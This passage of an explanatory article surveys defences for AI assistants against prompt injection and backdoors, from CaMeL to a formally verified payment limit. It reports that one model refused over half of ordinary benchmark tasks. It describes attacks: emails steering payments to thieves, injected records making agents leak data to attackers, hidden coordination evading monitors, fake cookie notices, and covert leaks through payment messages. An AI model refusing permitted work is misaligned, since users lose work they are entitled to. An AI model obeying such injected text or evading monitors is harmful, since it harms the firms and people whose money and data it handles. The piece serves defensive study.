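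A stricter rule, "never follow an instruction in an email", is easier to state but would stop the assistant from doing its job, because an invoice is itself a request to pay.

Benchmarks specify individual cases instead of defining safe behaviour in general. AgentDojo, a common test of resistance to prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). A program can check whether an attack achieved one of those goals.

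### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger in the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models, an auditor cannot feasibly find a backdoor even with access to the weights.

The paper's theorems concern classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. In its example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it uses to work out how to change the last few digits of a requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

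Write h for an honestly trained classifier and h̃ for one with a backdoor. The key lets its holder turn any input x into a similar input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

is negligible. The paper has two main theorems:

| | Theorem for any classifier | Theorem for random features |
|---|---|---|
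| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points, are hard to solve |
| Models covered | Classifiers from any training procedure | Networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called Random Fourier Features |
| What the inspector may use | Queries to the model | All the weights and the training data |
| What the inspector cannot do | Find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |

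Cryptographers widely accept both assumptions. The theorems are narrower than people sometimes suggest, because neither shows that a large language model can hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights. They do imply that no efficient inspection method can work for every model, so an auditor who finds no backdoor needs some further reason to conclude that there isn't one.

A proof that the developer trained the model as declared wouldn't necessarily help. In the random-features theorem, the dishonest trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. So the proof would have to cover those numbers too, for example by having the verifier supply them.

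*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples cannot hide a backdoor this well. Training that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is also a way to learn the rule, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and reconstruct it. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this result.

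The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger. The result also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training. A model's owner can do both, unlike a stranger who plants poisoned web pages, and the owner is one of the parties that public verification is supposed to check.

### Agents that are secure only separately

Suppose the firm splits its assistant in two. The mail agent reads email but has no access to the bank. The payment agent can pay, but it takes instructions only from the mail agent and never reads email. No email can make the mail agent pay anyone itself, and no outsider can directly instruct the payment agent. But an email that fools the mail agent can make it instruct the payment agent to pay.

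In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) call security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They add that agents could hide their coordination in messages that look harmless even to a monitor who sees all of them. They deliberately anticipate threats that people have not yet widely observed, so the paper is better evidence of what could happen than of how often it happens.

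Researchers can prove some guarantees for groups of agents, but only under strong assumptions. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) have several agents answer the same question and select the answer most similar to the others. If most of the agents are honest, this provably limits how far the rest can shift the result. But the limit is measured by similarity of meaning, so a payment order with one wrong digit in the account number could still fall within it. If the agents are copies of one model, an email that manipulates one would also tend to manipulate the others, so the honest majority could disappear at once.

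### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

These obstacles all arise from trying to prove that a model will behave well. The alternative is to treat the model as untrusted and prove limits on what the ordinary code that carries out its actions can do.

An early version of this idea appears in Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. One model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere developed the idea into a system called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. If the firm's owner types "Pay today's invoice from Miller", CaMeL works as follows:

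1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and pays.
2. The reading model extracts the account number and amount from the email.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from the email inherits the email's tag.
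4. Before each use of a tool, ordinary code checks the tags against a policy. For example, the policy might allow a payment only if the account number came from the firm's own supplier list.

Hidden text in the email could make the reading model return a thief's account number, but it couldn't add a step to the program, a property called control-flow integrity. The policy would then block the payment because the account number came from an email. Willison acknowledges that his earlier design lacked this check on data, so an attacker could have redirected a document by changing the recipient's address.

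Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. They did not claim to have solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain its policies, and people who must approve too many actions start approving everything.

### When CaMeL agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three cooperating agents its own copy of CaMeL. A user asked the lead agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Both agents kept to their original plans, but the lead agent included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sent the messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request, including the injected instruction, as coming from its user, so it added a step and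 emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction to the next. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask, some request makes this possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted data source.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses to mix them. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attack trials for each model and setting:

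| Model | Ordinary tasks completed: no CaMeL / separate CaMeL / multi-CaMeL | Successful attacks, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% | 1.5% / 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% |

Claude Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused more than half of the ordinary tasks. It completed 91.1% of the tasks it accepted without CaMeL, and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

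The paper describes the additional drop in task completion from separate CaMeL to multi-CaMeL as modest for the strongest models. The total drop is larger, with GPT-5.5 falling from 87% of tasks completed to 66%. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. For example, an assistant can't plan how to follow a checklist in an attachment until it has read the checklist.

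GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so this test can't show how much CaMeL would help it against a more inventive attacker. The case for multi-CaMeL depends mainly on the argument about its design, which holds only if the interpreter tracks data correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues note a known gap in this tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable keeps its trusted tag even though its value depends on the email. A verifier would therefore have to examine the interpreter's code as well as the design.

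### Checking plans, and agents that click

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before the program runs. Their software turns the program into a diagram of every path it could take, then uses a model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams exhaustively, to look for violations of a rule. One sample rule is:

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

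**AG** means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model can try to repair the program. The diagram simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe programs, but it is designed not to miss violations.

This rule would stop the invoice assistant from working, because the amount always comes from somebody else's invoice. The firm needs a rule that accepts an untrusted amount but limits its size. CaMeLoT leaves such rules to CaMeL's checks at run time, because the amount isn't known when the planning model writes the program.

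Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a program with branches for everything the screen might show. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five for AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

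Control-flow integrity also prevented less harm in this setting. The researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program already included a step for clicking cookie notices, so the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. The researchers call this "branch steering".

Other designs also give up usefulness for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes patterns by 11 researchers that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

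### A payment limit that holds whatever the model outputs

If the firm mainly wants to protect its money, it can use a small payment module, which is much simpler than CaMeL. The module holds the only credential for the firm's bank account. Its source code is public, anyone can reproduce the build, and it runs in an attested TEE. The closed model can propose any payment, but only the module can make one.

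The module stores a list L of approved account numbers and the total T, in euros, that it has committed to pay today. When it receives an order to pay amount a to account p, it does the following:

1. It refuses the order unless p is in L, a is greater than zero, and T + a ≤ 500.
2. It adds a to T and saves the new total.
3. It sends the order to the bank.

At midnight it sets T back to zero. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that no step of the program can make false. The module's invariant is:

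*Every payment sent today went to an account in L, and sum of today's payments ≤ T ≤ 500.*

The proof is by induction. At midnight the module has sent nothing and T is zero, so the statement is true. Suppose it is true before an order arrives. If the module refuses the order, nothing changes. If it accepts, p is in L and the new total is at most 500. The sum of payments and T both rise by a, so the sum still can't exceed T. If the machine crashes after saving the total but before paying, T is too high, which can delay a genuine payment but can't break the limit.

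The proof makes no assumption about the model and doesn't use its weights, so they can stay secret. It covers every possible sequence of orders, including those from a backdoored model or an attacker who has taken over the rest of the assistant. The module would reject the 4,800-euro order. It would accept an order of 300 euros from a listed supplier, then reject a second 300-euro order because the total would be 600.

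Chu claims to prove that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. The payment module is consistent with this claim because it applies the same limit whether or not the assistant has been hijacked, and so does not rely on detecting attacks.

A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, can check this argument against the module's actual code, and anyone can repeat the check. The payment module might need only a few hundred lines, and much larger programs have been verified this way. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, after about 20 person-years of work.

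The proof would expose some easy mistakes. Without the check that a is greater than zero, an order for −1,000 euros would lower T and allow larger payments. If the module handled two orders at once, it could check both against a total of zero and pay 300 euros for each.

Other failures can come from outside the code. The machine's host usually controls the disk and the clock, even when it can't read the TEE's memory. It could restore an old file in which T is zero, move the clock past midnight several times a day, or start a second copy of the module with its own total. The module therefore needs an outside record of the total and a trustworthy source for the date, and the key server must give the credential to only one copy. The firm must also control L with a key that the assistant never holds, or a thief could persuade the assistant by email to add the thief's account. Getting from "attested"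 to "secure" still depends on the other premises as well, such as a sound hardware key.

The firm could ask its bank to enforce the same limit, and for many firms this would be the simplest solution. It avoids the problems with disks and clocks, and the firm already trusts its bank. But outsiders can't inspect the bank's code, so they would have to trust the bank to enforce the limit.

### What the limit leaves open

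An attacker can still cause payments that the rules allow. A dishonest supplier on the list could trick the assistant into paying 500 euros a day, or 15,000 euros over 30 days if nobody notices. An attacker could also use up the limit every morning with pointless payments to honest suppliers, leaving genuine bills unpaid.

The module doesn't protect the firm's mail either. A hijacked assistant could forward confidential messages without using the bank account. It could also leak information through an approved payment, because a standard euro transfer can include a message of up to 140 characters, long enough for a password. The module could close that gap by restricting the message to an invoice number from the firm's records.

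The limit also makes the assistant less useful, because a person has to approve a genuine invoice for 4,800 euros. The email that fooled the assistant may also fool that person.

### How far formal guarantees can go

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-part approach meant to provide formal guarantees for much more capable systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the payment module, the world model only has to describe how the bank responds to orders, and the specification is the invariant.

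Sceptics doubt that this approach can cover the most serious harms. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, such as computer code, but that the most worrying threats from AI involve physical systems too complex to model. Even the payment module's proof depends on its world model. If a bank automatically forwards payments from a closed account to a new one, the module can obey its rule while the money reaches an account that isn't on the list.

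The work on screen-based agents supports the sceptics' doubts about specification. A rule can govern "send money" because that action always means the same thing, but a click at a certain point on the screen might close a window or delete a file, depending on what the screen shows. Foerster and colleagues conclude that, for these agents, any defence against misleading data will be probabilistic.

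AI could make proofs easier to produce, but that wouldn't ensure they prove the right thing. Nikolaou and colleagues can use a language model to translate a user's request into logical rules, and ordinary code then rejects rules that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist. If the model writes a valid rule that differs from what the user meant, the checker may correctly prove the wrong statement. Somebody still has to read the rule and check that it matches what the user meant. The firm's owner can do this for a 500-euro limit, but probably not for a specification of everything an assistant should and shouldn't do.

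The sceptics seem right about broad properties such as "the assistant acts in the firm's interest", which nobody has yet guaranteed for a general-purpose agent. But their objection is weak against narrow limits on particular actions. The firm could add a mail module and prove that it sends only to addresses on the contact list. To prove that no confidential information reaches a competitor, the firm would first have to define "confidential" for every sentence its staff might write.
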